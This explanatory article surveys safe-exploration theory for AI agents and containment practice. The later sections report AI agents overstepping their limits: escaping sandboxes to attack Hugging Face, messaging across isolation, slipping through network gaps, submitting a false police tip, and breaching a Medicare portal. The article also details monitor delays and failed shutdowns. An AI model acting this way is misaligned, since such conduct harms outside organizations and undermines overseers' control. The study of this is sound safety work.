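The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor shrinks at the same rate as the regret bound, so the middle columns below give both, with L = 1 and all other factors omitted.

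| Dimensions | A million rounds | A trillion rounds | Extra rounds needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 10⁴ times as many |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 10⁶ times as many |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 10¹⁰ times as many |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10²² times as many |

An agent that took a million steps per second would need more than 300 million years to take 10²² steps. Cutting the bound tenfold also requires asking the mentor 10⁵ times as many questions in two dimensions and 10²¹ times as many in ten.

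These numbers come from an upper bound, so an agent may do better in practice. They are high because the agent starts with no knowledge and must ask questions across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent records of the mentor's past decisions at the start, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

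### Earning reward without resets

An agent that avoids catastrophe can still be useless, so in the later paper Plaut and colleagues study whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions have lasting effects and nobody resets it. The world may have infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. They measure regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor's first action leads to heaven and the agent's leads to hell, the regret includes all the reward that the agent misses from then on.

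The proof builds up to this problem in three reductions, each using a solution to an easier problem to solve a harder one.

1. From constant answers to occasional answers. Take any algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it sees the right answer in every round. Now let it see the answer in only about k random rounds out of T. Its mistakes in those rounds are a fair sample of all its mistakes, so the total is about T/k times as large.
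2. From ordinary mistakes to catastrophes. Add the familiarity check, which limits the harm from each mistake to Lε.
3. From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The algorithm stays the same, and only the analysis changes.

The third reduction works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, and the proof can use payoffs that describe the chance of ending up in any given group of states. This shows that the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in a good state at any point in the run. If these probabilities differ by at most r and each reward is between 0 and 1, the agent loses about r per step, or about rT over a run of T steps.

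In two dimensions, this means losing on the order of 10 percent of the maximum reward over a million steps and 1 percent over a trillion. The result requires a further form of local generalization, in which the action the mentor would take in a similar state leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own choice in the current state. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes world without resets or a limit on the world's size.

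### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a similar result for worlds with finitely many states. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and what happens next.

The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes one of the best long-term actions with at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 1 percent, the advisor may choose mediocre but safe actions 99 percent of the time. An earlier version of the theory required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains how the new version relaxed this requirement.

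The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

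The walker in the earlier example knows that exactly one of two bridges will hold her weight. An agent in her position has two hypotheses, and under each of them a sane advisor would never cross the weak bridge. Neither bridge passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor. Once it sees the advisor cross the left bridge, it can discard the hypothesis that the left one is weak.

For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, the bound on total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations as H^(1/4). With a horizon of 100 million steps, H^(1/4) is only 100. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, N, roughly as N^(3/2). If the agent is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, N is about a million, and the regret bound is useful only when the horizon exceeds about 10³⁶ steps.

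| | Asking a mentor | Delegating to an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Infinitely many | Finitely many |
| What the agent must know in advance | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| What the agent learns from | The mentor's answers | The advisor's actions and every change of state |
| What the proof guarantees | Performance close to the mentor's | Performance close to the best possible |

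Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask the mentor about every one. This isn't possible in the real world, so an agent there needs some way to judge which situations are similar.

### Can the mentor answer in time?

Both models assume that help arrives before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres while a mentor thinks for five seconds. The agent needs a safe way to wait, and stopping halfway through a task is often unsafe.

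The theorems also limit how often one agent asks over a long run, but not how many agents ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but a sudden rise in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to traffic jams.

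Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes two minutes. Four people can handle that. If a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the service needs 200 people.

The same event may also cut off the mentor. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected the blackout had disrupted the mobile network connecting the cars to their remote helpers. Waymo has responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help in the next blackout, but not in an emergency that nobody has prepared for.

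### Does the mentor stay careful?

The agent's guarantee is only as good as its mentor. If the mentor has an even chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, an agent with the same chance has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

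A careful mentor may also become careless after too many questions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove users are careless.

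Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or about 14 percent. They blocked roughly 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Users seem to read longer plans more carefully, since they reject 39 percent of them.

A tired person's answer depends partly on how many questions came before it, whereas the theory assumes that the mentor's answer depends only on the situation. Asking more makes the algorithm safer, but beyond some point it may make the answers worse. In ten dimensions, the algorithm would ask in about half of its first million rounds. The model's mentor has to name an action herself, which is harder to do without thinking than approving a command, but also takes longer.

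An agent could also corrupt the advice it gets, for example by misleading the mentor. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a further result of Kosoy's. Under certain assumptions, a delegative agent never lets anyone tamper with its advice or rewards, and even the advisor cannot lead it into a state where this happens.

### Does the agent know what kind of policy to learn?

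The proof requires a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This is a standard assumption in online learning, but someone still has to choose the class, and the proof doesn't apply if that class leaves out the mentor's policy.

Suppose the agent assumes a single cutoff, with action A below it and B above it, but the mentor actually takes A everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6. If situations are spread evenly, the best single-cutoff policy is to take A everywhere, which is wrong in a fifth of cases. The familiarity check catches most of these errors, because the mentor has never taken A near the middle of the range. But the agent will keep proposing A there, so it will have to ask for help in nearly a fifth of rounds forever.

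The mentor may also use information that the agent doesn't have. A doctor may choose a different treatment because a patient sounds confused on the phone, while the agent sees only the patient's chart. The doctor may then treat two patients with the same chart differently, and no policy based only on the chart can match the doctor's choices. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the agent can observe everything relevant.

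A larger class is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but it also makes the calculations harder. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and a run of a million rounds, the standard limit on the length of the list of candidate policies is about 10⁷⁶. The agent would have to update the weights on this list after every spot check.

### Does the agent know when to ask?

The algorithm measures the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they call building such a detector a major open problem.

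Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested simpler detectors in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. In the tests, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert program for help when it was unsure.

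Asking for help always improved the results. But when the agent based its requests on how unsure it was about its next action, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because help came earlier. Using a detector for unusual images to decide when to ask worked only about as well as asking at random. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation of the game probably did not include the coin, because the agent had never needed to notice it. No measure of distance based on that representation could have shown that the coin had moved.

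Language-model agents can have a similar problem. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several necessary facts in each. Agents could get these facts from a simulated colleague, but only by asking the right questions. Four models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but 5 to 39 percent when they had to decide what to ask.

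Most of the gaps became visible only after the work began. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of them when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. An agent therefore can't resolve all its questions before it takes its first irreversible step.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. Reinforcement learning also made a 32-billion-parameter model better at asking and at solving the tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. However, the benchmark tests whether an agent notices missing information, and an agent can have every fact it needs for a task and still not notice that the task is dangerous.

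### Can the agent surpass its mentor?

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent aims to match its mentor and cannot discover a safer action than the mentor's. This is a serious limitation for an agent that may become more capable than its supervisors.

Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor because it works out the best policy on its own and uses the advisor mainly to rule out traps. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor who acts at random can count as sane, and the agent will still learn to act nearly as well as possible. MIRI also describes a variant in which the agent can limit catastrophes that the advisor could not have handled alone.

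An agent can also improve the mentor's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can either use its own prediction or pay an expert for one and then correct it. Suppose a weather forecaster's temperatures are 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors that have a variance of 1. The average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, so a learner whose own predictions have an average squared error of 4 would not pay for the forecasts. Once it learns to subtract 3 degrees, the forecasts' error falls to 1, and they are worth buying at any fee below 3, measured in units of squared error.

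Montreuil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the learner's total regret grows only slightly faster than √T. On four streams of test data, their method also had lower losses than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. But the learner finds out the true outcome in every round, whether or not it asked for an answer, and the loss from any error has a known upper limit.

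An agent facing catastrophic risks has neither advantage. If the mentor avoids a safe action, the agent never sees what would have happened. If the mentor recommends an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent will probably see nothing wrong the first few hundred times it follows the advice.

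## Hazards nobody has listed

SafeOpt can avoid a danger whose location isn't specified in advance, as long as it gets readings of the right quantity. In the dial example, falling margin readings kept it away from the settings that break the machine, but it had no readings that indicated overheating. Overheating was an unlisted hazard, meaning a danger that nobody had set up a constraint or sensor to track.

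A better learning algorithm may not help an agent recognize a hazard nobody has listed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. It suggests comparing such a classifier with an idealized predictor whose performance no practical method can beat. If the ideal predictor makes the same mistake, the algorithm is not at fault, and someone has to supply information that the data lack. An agent that has worked only on copies of a database may also lack information it needs when it first works on a real one.

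### What a guarantee could promise

A guarantee against unlisted hazards has to cover a whole class of events without naming them. An event here is anything that a computer program could recognize in the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, such as an email to an outside address. Most events are harmless, so forbidding the whole class would rule out nearly everything the agent could do, and forbidding only the harmful events would require a list of harms.

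Researchers have instead proved that an agent will not be the first to cause an event in the class, though a mentor may be. This guarantee rules out unguided exploration, because Cohen and colleagues showed that such exploration leads an asymptotically optimal agent to cause every event that stays within its reach.

On the dial, "the setting is above 0.2" is an event of this sort. If the mentor has never gone above 0.2, the agent won't either, so it avoids overheating the machine even without a temperature sensor. Like SafeOpt, it will also never try setting 2.

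### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has a collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about what it will observe and how much reward it will earn. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

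Suppose three models have probabilities of 80, 16 and 4 percent, and β is 95 percent. The agent keeps the two most probable. A familiar plan earns 0.7 in both, while a new plan earns 1.0 in one and 0.3 in the other, so the agent sticks with the familiar plan. If another plan is disastrous only in the 4 percent model, the agent will miss the danger unless β is at least 96 percent.

For any event E, the safety proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until E happens, the agent's experience fits both worlds equally well, so no evidence can favor the real world over the imaginary one. If β is high enough to include the imaginary world, any plan that would immediately cause E scores zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor.

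The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's share of the agent's initial belief. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a probability of 99 percent.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so this one also defers to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor and defers less and less often. It can earn more if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, because the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

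In a forum post with the same title, michaelcohen (2020), the paper's first author, suggests the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Designers would need an upper limit on the event's complexity but not a formal definition of it. He also describes an agent unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward if the second hypothesis were true, but a pessimistic agent that takes both seriously would leave the keyboard alone because seizing it would upset the operators.

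### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect without searching for the worst model. Their Golden Handcuffs agent maximizes ordinary expected reward. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior, its beliefs before any experience, also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The agent learns to expect good rewards in familiar situations but can't rule out −L in new ones, so entering a new situation risks a large loss for little gain.

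Suppose the agent expects 0.9 if it carries on as usual, and a new plan offers 1.0 with a chance p of disaster. The new plan is worth

(1 − p)·1 + p·(−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

If the worst reward the agent can represent is 0, it accepts the plan whenever p is below 0.1. If the worst is −99, it accepts only when p is below 0.001.

The agent also has a safety trigger, which hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or lower. Real rewards are never negative, so such a low value can come only from the possibility of −L. The last column of the table assumes that the best plan would otherwise earn 1.

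| Worst imaginable reward | Agent accepts the new plan if the risk is below | Agent yields if its best plan has a risk of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Never |
| −99 | 0.1% | 2% |
| −9,999 | 0.001% | 0.02% |

Designers can get the same effect by keeping the real rewards near the top of the range. An agent that assumes rewards run from 0 to 1 but only receives rewards between 0.99 and 1 is as cautious as one with an L of 99.

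The prior supplies p for each new plan, so nobody has to estimate it. Like AIXI's, this prior covers all computable environments and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length. It therefore includes, for every event that has never happened, a world that matches all the agent's experience but gives a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. If a short program can recognize the event, this world needs only a little extra code and so keeps a substantial weight.

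The safety theorem follows from this. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimizing policy, meaning the agent's own reward-seeking behaviour, never triggers E until a mentor has. Unlike the guarantee of Cohen and Hutter, this one has no probability of failure.

One precedent may not be enough for the agent to copy the mentor. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the formula in the proof implies that the event must have happened at least 36 times before the optimizing policy can cause it.

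### What counts as simple

The theorem protects against events that a short program can recognize as they happen. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) illustrates this with directions to a driver. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction even if the bridge is very far away. "Exit number N" takes more information as N grows. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't know that an exit is the last one when she reaches it.

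A program can fairly easily detect when an office agent emails someone outside the company, by comparing the address with the company's own. Detecting an email that betrays a colleague's trust is harder, because the program would need to understand the colleague, the message and what she had said in confidence.

Events that are easy to describe can be trivial. For example, "step number one million" is a short description, so a sufficiently cautious agent may defer to a mentor at that step even though nothing unusual is happening.

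Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the theorem requires. A 100-byte program has 800 bits, so covering every event that such a program can recognize would take an L above 10²⁴⁰. Designers could choose a programming language in which dangerous events have short descriptions, but they would first have to know which events are dangerous.

### What caution costs

The other theorem concerns performance. At random moments, less and less often, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while so that it can learn by watching. Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent's expected future reward at each step with what the best mentor would get on average if it took over then. They proved that, for any fixed amount, the share of steps at which the agent falls short by more than that amount shrinks over time. Apart from constants, the number of such steps in the first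 T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). For comparison, T^(2/3) is 1 percent of T when T is a million and 0.01 percent when T is a trillion.

The bound on the total squared shortfall has large constants, though. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The shortfall at each step is at most 1, so the total can never exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until this term is below T. With an L of 99, that takes more than 200 trillion steps, and every doubling of L multiplies this number by about 64. The agent may do much better than the bound, but nobody has tested this.

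The expected number of times the agent yields for safety also has a limit proportional to L. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10 percent per step and the real environment takes a 1,000-bit program to describe, the limit is about 690,000 over the agent's whole life. A real office or city would take a far longer program.

Like asymptotic optimality, the performance theorem covers only how well the agent does from its current position onwards, so protection from traps has to come from the safety theorem.

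Under the two theorems, an agent with several mentors learns to compete with the best of them, but any one of them can set a precedent. Adding a brilliant but reckless mentor would therefore raise the standard of performance but weaken the protection.

### Why not just stay close to human behaviour?

Developers often try to prevent strange behaviour by penalizing a model for moving too far from a base model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. After a simple event that has never happened before, past data doesn't settle what people would do, so a predictor that keeps many possibilities open gives some probability to many things they would never do. A reward-seeking agent can pick one of these with little penalty. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep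 occurring. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned more reward when its student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers capped how far each whole conversation could drift from the base model. Under the looser of two caps, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The tighter cap allowed only behaviour that the base model would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations, but the teacher still often stayed silent. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you."

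One proposal is to replace the base model with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. The agent asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic model efficiently.

### Harms that the theorem misses

The Golden Handcuffs theorem limits which policy is in control when an event first occurs. Suppose the optimizing policy leaves a heater on, and the house catches fire an hour later. If fire is a simple event, the safety trigger hands control to a mentor as soon as smoke appears in the agent's data. The house still burns, but the theorem holds because the mentor is in control when the fire counts as having happened. The agent has a strong reason to switch the heater off only if it foresees the fire.

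In the forum post, michaelcohen points out that "taking an action that will probably lead to a fire" is also an event, and it happens immediately. But a program has to predict the future to recognize that event, so it may be much more complex than a program that recognizes a fire.

Gradual harm raises a similar problem. If a factory agent releases a little waste each day, "total waste has passed 1,000 tonnes" is a simple event as long as the total is in the agent's data. There may be no such event if an agent slowly makes its users dependent on its advice, because no short program identifies the day the dependence became harmful.

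An agent might also build a successor that lacks its safety constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor, a problem Ebtekar and Cohen leave to future work. If no mentor has ever launched another agent, doing so may itself be a simple unprecedented event. But software agents routinely start other programs, and a program that identifies a dangerous successor among them could be long, so launching one might not count as a simple event.

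### Can anyone build it?

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its prior is impossible to compute exactly. Cohen and Hutter's approach can restrict the prior to programs with limited time and memory, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen reply that neural networks may already approximate this kind of reasoning, so developers might be able to adapt existing training methods. michaelcohen worries that approximations would ruin the safety results. He imagines an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

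The theorems also require a broad prior. The performance theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment. The safety proof doesn't, but it does require the prior to include the imaginary worlds in which new events lead to −L. A neural network that has learned to rule out such worlds would lose the protection.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study agents whose models leave some outcomes unpredicted. They note that treating these gaps as ignorance does not inherently justify assuming the worst. Designers choose −L because they consider an unforeseen catastrophe worse than a missed opportunity.

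That choice rules out useful novelty as well as dangerous novelty. If an agent could cure a disease that no mentor can cure, "the patient has recovered" might be a simple event without a precedent, and the agent would avoid it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. They also say experiments are needed to show whether any value of L gives enough safety and performance for real tasks.

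Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, doubts that a method that has no information about human values can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. An agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful because they think people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. A pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns, as long as this did not require causing anything new that a short program could recognize.

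## Which conditions hold for AI agents in use

Nobody has built the Golden Handcuffs agent. The agents that people use today are language models connected to tools, and their developers control them with isolation, monitoring and human review. No theorem guarantees that these measures work, but each either restores one of the five premises of the safety proof or reduces the need for that premise. How many premises hold depends mostly on where the agent works.

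| Premise | Tuning a robot controller | Coding agent in a resettable sandbox | Agent with live internet access | Staged medical prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A safe seed | Holds: a stable controller exists | Hardly needed while the boundary holds | Weak: reading public pages is mostly safe, but submitting something may not be | Mostly holds: a short list of treatments for a mild condition |
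| 2. A known safety function, observed in every trial | Holds for the listed limits | Needed for the boundary, where an alarm gives no margin | Fails: outsiders bear the harm, and reports may take months | Partly holds: doctors check every decision at first, later a sample |
| 3. Smoothness with a known bound | Plausible, but engineers usually guess the bound | Not needed while the boundary holds | Fails: similar forms can have very different consequences | Plausible for most patients, but nobody knows the bound |
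| 4. Trials that do not change the system | Holds, apart from wear | The reset restores it | Fails | Roughly holds from one patient to the next, fails for each patient |
| 5. Few enough dimensions | Holds: usually fewer than ten settings | Not needed for safety | Fails | Holds for treatments, fails for patients |

The robot comes closest to meeting all five premises because engineers set up the problem to meet them. But they rarely know how smooth the safety function is, and they can leave out a constraint, as in the drone crash. Developers of language-model agents start much further from meeting the premises.

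### What a sandbox restores

A coding agent in a resettable sandbox works on a copy of a project inside an isolated computer. When a run ends, the developer discards the copy and starts the next run with a fresh one. This restores premise 4 and removes most of the need for the others. An agent that deletes the whole project has destroyed only a copy, so it doesn't need a safe seed or a slope limit. The huge number of possible commands slows learning but doesn't make it more dangerous.

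All of this applies only to effects inside the sandbox. The developer still has to know whether anything gets out, and a monitor that looks for outside connections detects an escape only after it has happened.

OpenAI had to deal with this twice in 2026. In July, its agents escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part in the attack. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that agents that should have been isolated from one another also exchanged messages. So premise 4 had failed inside the sandbox too, because what one agent did could affect another agent's run.

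*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, requiring stronger isolation and extending its monitoring. The monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

On 20 September, an agent in training that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most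 capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and closed the gap.

A few questions to a chatbot are a minor harm. The timing is more worrying, because the escape came only a month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation.

### The containment OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the current arrangements. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company accepts it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, that is, on a model having learned to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore trains its most capable models without an internet connection. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026).

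The stored copy removes a hazard and also a source of information. If an agent fills in a form on a stored page, the form isn't sent to the real site, so the agent can't learn what would have happened there. An agent that had worked only on copies of a hospital database would have the same gap in its experience.

Three barriers now surround each job. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they have found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

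Several barriers, unlike a single alarm, can show how close an agent came to escaping. If a test agent gets through the first barrier and stops at the second, the engineers learn about a weakness before an escape happens. How much protection the extra barriers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each barrier fails in 1 attempt out of 100. Three independent barriers would all fail in 1 attempt out of a million, but if a single flaw opens all three, they would all fail in 1 attempt out of 100. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

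The company also built a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system breaks down, model output stops as well.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or an automatic rule, decides to stop the job. Suppose an escaped agent sends one request every ten seconds. With the delays of 20 September, it would send about 108 requests before a person acknowledged the alert and another 900 before the manual shutdown. Control Room would cut the 900 to three or four, but it would not prevent the first 90, which come before any alert. Even one request may be too many if it causes something that cannot be undone.

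*Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects the same rigour to be hard to reach for AI, because each new level of capability brings unforeseeable complexity.

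The induction behind LoSBO can rely on measurements from earlier trials only because the function stays the same. Resetting an agent's sandbox restores the files but doesn't undo the changes that each round of training makes to the model. A boundary that held against the model before a round of training may not hold afterwards, so the tests have to start again.

### When nobody notices that the boundary is open

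A boundary can also fail before the agent does anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, so attacks that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real organizations.

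Once an agent can act outside its sandbox, safe exploration depends on all the premises that the sandbox had made unnecessary, and none of them holds. For example, the agent has no safe seed for the real internet, because nobody expected it to have access.

It also took Anthropic a long time to find all the cases. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

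### An agent on the live internet

A sandboxed agent can't book a flight or answer a customer, so developers eventually have to let agents act outside the sandbox. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on.

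Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what went wrong when Claude had such access. The cases fall into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

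Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports an incident that began on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam.

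CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip is a clear example of premise 3 failing. A newsletter form and a police tip form may have the same boxes for a name, an email address and a message. An agent that has submitted 100 newsletter forms without trouble has learned very little about a form that goes to a murder investigation. A better encoding would record who receives the message and what they will do with it, but the agent has to work both out for every page it visits.

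Premise 2 also failed, because the people affected had no part in the trial and the developer did not hear from them. A learning algorithm that used the records from that summer would have counted the false tip as a safe trial for 81 days. At 100 forms a day, it would have sent 8,100 more before the first correction.

A breach in Australia took about as long to be disclosed. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later. The company said that the exposed material consisted of aggregate data and file names and that the agent had accessed no patient records, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's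 Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Emails and texts suggest there were delays within the government too (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). So even after a developer finds a harmful trial, the people who could assess the damage may not hear about it promptly.

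The most alarming rate comes from a test that deliberately gave the agent internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

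That is about one run in five, but it is a poor guide to everyday use, because the task was to break into something and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. The 481 million transcripts don't give an everyday rate either, since in many of them the agent had no internet access and therefore no opportunity. Nobody has yet published how often an agent with ordinary tasks and live internet access does something it should not, which is the rate an engineer would want.

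### Staged prescribing in Utah

In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has treated real patients from the start. Since 5 October 2026, it has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. But it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and oversight loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

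| Patients | What the doctor does | When the doctor could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient gets the drug |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards | After the patient may have started using it |
| From then on | Checks a weekly sample | Afterwards, and only if it is in the sample |

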